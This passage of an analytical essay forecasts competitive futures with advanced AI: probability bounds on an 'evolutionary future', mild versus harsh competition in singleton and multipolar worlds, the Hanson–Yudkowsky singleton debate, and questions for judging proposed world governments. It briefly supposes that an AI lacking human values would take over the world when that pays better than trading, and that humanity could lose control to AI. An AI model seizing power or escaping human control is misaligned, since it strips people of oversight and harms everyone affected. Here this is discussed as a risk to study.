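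Rulers who escape competitive pressure by either route can use their freedom badly, as a singleton's rulers can. For example, the rulers of an island that no navy can reach could shelter people there or hold them captive.

### From a lower bound to a forecast

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three routes failed. If it couldn't, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given no world government or strong coordination)

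Suppose these probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is 0.168, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about 17 per cent. This assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI systems first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that either happens, the bound falls to about 13 per cent.

Assadi uses the formula to argue that people should dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of the routes will work. Moderate confidence in each route can be enough to justify that overall confidence. Someone who gives each route a 78 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets a lower bound of only about 1 per cent on the probability of an evolutionary future.

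But the risk can be much higher than the lower bound. In a footnote, Assadi explains that at least one of the three conditions is necessary for avoiding an evolutionary future, but not sufficient. In the example with a bound of 17 per cent, the other 83 per cent covers every world in which at least one condition holds, including worlds where nobody uses the opportunity to avoid an evolutionary future. If a quarter of those worlds become evolutionary anyway, that adds 21 percentage points, for a total of 38 per cent, more than twice the bound.

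The chance of mild competition needs a separate calculation, because a ruler may deliberately choose harsh contests:

P(mild) = P(singleton) × P(mild given singleton) + P(multipolar) × P(mild given multipolar)

Suppose a singleton has a probability of 0.6, and competition would be mild in half of all singletons but only a tenth of multipolar worlds. Then

P(mild) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

Someone who assumes that every singleton is mild replaces the 0.5 with 1 and gets 0.64, nearly twice as much. These numbers are illustrative, but ignoring any nonzero chance that a singleton is harsh makes the forecast too optimistic.

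The formula also affects which improvements seem most valuable. Raising the chance of a singleton from 0.6 to 0.7 raises P(mild) by 4 percentage points, whereas the gain would be 9 points if every singleton were mild. Raising the chance that a singleton is mild from 0.5 to 0.6 raises P(mild) by 6 points, so in this example improving a possible singleton does more good than making one more likely. If competition were less likely to be mild in a singleton than in a multipolar world, making a singleton more likely would lower P(mild).

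An average can also hide large differences between singletons. Suppose the 0.6 probability of a singleton consists of a 0.2 chance of one formed by agreement, which would be mild 80 per cent of the time, and a 0.4 chance of one formed by conquest, which would be mild 35 per cent of the time. Overall, a singleton still has a 50 per cent chance of being mild. But moving 10 percentage points of probability from a multipolar world to a singleton raises P(mild) by 7 points if the singleton is formed by agreement and by only 2.5 if it is formed by conquest.

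All the probabilities must refer to the same period and use the same definitions. A world government might be mild for a century and harsh for the next million years. A permanent alliance of several powers might count as a singleton or as strong coordination, but a forecaster can't count it as both.

### One AI or many

Writers on advanced AI often divide possible futures into those that one AI controls and those in which many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate. The distinction is useful for some purposes. If one AI will control everything, people may have only one chance to give it good goals, whereas if there are many, people may be able to learn from the failures of the early ones.

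The division is less useful for predicting competition, because it conflates the number of top-level powers with the number of competitors. Billions of AIs could trade, sue and bankrupt each other under one world government. Many AIs that could reliably stop any one of them from taking over might even count together as a singleton, in Bostrom's broad sense of "agency".

People who make this division sometimes also argue that wealth and ownership would mean nothing under a single controlling AI, because the AI could rearrange all property as it liked and people would own things only with its permission. That is right if the AI actually distributes everything itself. For example, nobody would need to save for a house if the AI assigned houses by a plan that ignored savings.

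But the AI might only keep the peace, enforce contracts and leave markets running, like the world government that guarded the wells during the drought. It could confiscate the wells at any time, but until it did, ownership would determine who drinks. Existing governments can also seize property, and ownership matters a great deal under them. Property might be less secure under a singleton because owners couldn't move their wealth to another country, but people would still have reason to compete for it.

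A forecaster therefore also needs to ask who owns the AIs. Goldstein and Salib distinguish four possibilities: a government owns one dominant system, a few companies compete fiercely, cheap systems are good enough for most work and have many owners, or billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour. A world government could permit any of these, and they would lead to very different kinds of competition.

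### Whether a singleton is desirable

Much of the dispute about whether anyone should want a singleton goes back to an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent" for several reasons, which apply differently to internal and external competition.

The wasteful spending on defence that Yudkowsky expected comes from external competition, and a singleton would remove most of it. The race for the stars could happen with or without a singleton. Yudkowsky also feared that a sadist might torture a vast population of captive minds in a private star system, with defences that kept out all rescuers. A singleton could break through those defences, but would first have to look inside and decide that the captives mattered.

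A commenter on the exchange added that people are unsure what is morally right and may want to change course later. A singleton can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonisers. This is a good reason to keep independent colonisers from spreading too soon, but a weaker reason to expect that a singleton's mistakes will be reversible. If a singleton let its own citizens spread and multiply without restraint, dissolving it wouldn't bring them back or revive the people they had displaced. Its rulers would also have to be willing to give up power.

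In *Total Tech Wars*, the post Yudkowsky was answering, Hanson mostly defends competition within a shared order. He argues that most conflicts in our society take place "within systems of peace and property", where the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. A singleton could maintain such a system, so his defence isn't an argument against having one.

Hanson was more worried about how a singleton would come about. In a total war, as he described it, each side thinks the other will accept nothing less than complete victory, so it refuses to cooperate and tolerates little dissent or luxury at home. He argued that such a war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. A project that announced its AI would take over the world could therefore provoke one, even if it had never attacked anybody. Yudkowsky replied that he did not want to fight the world, and that the nature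 of the technology might give one AI the chance to take over whether or not people talked about war. An AI that didn't share human values and could get 10 units of what it wanted by trading or 1,000 by taking over would presumably take over.

This part of the dispute concerns external competition before a singleton forms. Hanson agreed that it wasn't obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose the kind. Forethought warns that countries left out of the first project to build artificial general intelligence might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. It recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty.

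Hanson's later warnings are about what might happen after external competition ends. He has long worried that a world government might decay or forbid people to colonise space. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers a government that uses "futarchy", his proposal for letting people choose goals and using betting markets to find policies that would achieve them. If the government's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, it might be very good at preventing rivals while cultural changes led the population to shrink "comfortably toward extinction". Competition could be mild in that world, so a high P(mild) doesn't guarantee a good future.

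According to another post on Overcoming Bias, weak government may be a major reason there has been so much competition in the past. If so, the amount of competition in a singleton may depend heavily on how competent its government is. An incompetent world government could leave people competing much as they do now.

The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that a world government would prevent "foot voting", in which people move to a place whose government they prefer. This objection is mainly about losing external competition. Provinces with different laws could provide some of the same choice, but only if the central government let people move between them and let their laws differ.

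Goldstein and Salib show how a plan can aim at a better future and still be a worse bet. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and create a future worth 50 per cent of the best possible one, with a 20 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45 per cent. If failure is worth nothing, the takeover is worth only 10 per cent on average. It would need a success rate above 90 per cent to be the better choice, and a higher one still if failure could be worse than nothing. The figures are invented, but anyone who supports a particular singleton is making a similar bet on who will control it.

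### What to ask about a proposed singleton

A forecaster can estimate P(mild given singleton) more usefully by looking at the rules of a particular proposal:

1. Who may reproduce, and what do new people receive? If every AI had a vote, Goldstein and Salib point out, whoever could afford the most computers might be able to buy an election by creating voters. The fixed voting shares that Forethought recommends would stop any country in the coalition from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population. But if one country then grew a hundredfold while the others stayed the same size, each of its citizens would have only a hundredth of their former voting weight. Fixed votes also do nothing to stop incomes from falling to subsistence.

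2. How does the government assign resources that nobody owns yet? Goldstein and Salib defend letting people keep what they seize first, partly because later trade can move resources to whoever values them most. Rockefeller had an enormous early advantage in oil, but Standard Oil doesn't dominate the market today. They also warn that collective ownership can weaken the incentive to use resources well, and that dividing them among too many owners can make deals difficult. These are reasonable points about what happens after people have claimed the stars, but trade can't recover the fuel they burned racing to get there. Selling clear property rights before anyone sets out would avoid that race, as a lottery would.

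3. How does power pass to the next rulers? Goldstein and Salib argue that losers accept an election because they expect to have another chance of winning. Voters needn't know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. A forecaster should check whether the people in office can cancel the next election, change who may vote or imprison their opponents. If they can, losing once may mean losing for good, and candidates have much more reason to cheat or fight.

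4. What do losers keep, and who can take it away? Goldstein and Salib describe a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which the rich promise to share their wealth when a revolution seems likely. The poor don't believe them, because the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more credible, since it is hard to take the vote away again. But a singleton that could defeat any revolution would have less reason to make such a concession or honour it. A guaranteed income that the rulers can cancel at will is therefore much weaker evidence of mild competition than one that the losers have some power to defend.

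5. What does the government monitor, and what does it do with the information? To keep competition mild, it would have to look for hunger, forced labour, unpayable debts and illegal copying as well as weapons and conspiracies. Carlsmith points out that restraining competition could take intense foresight and control, including over conflicts inside the system. The same surveillance could help officials to rescue people or to persecute them, so a forecaster should also ask who can inspect the officials' records and overrule them.
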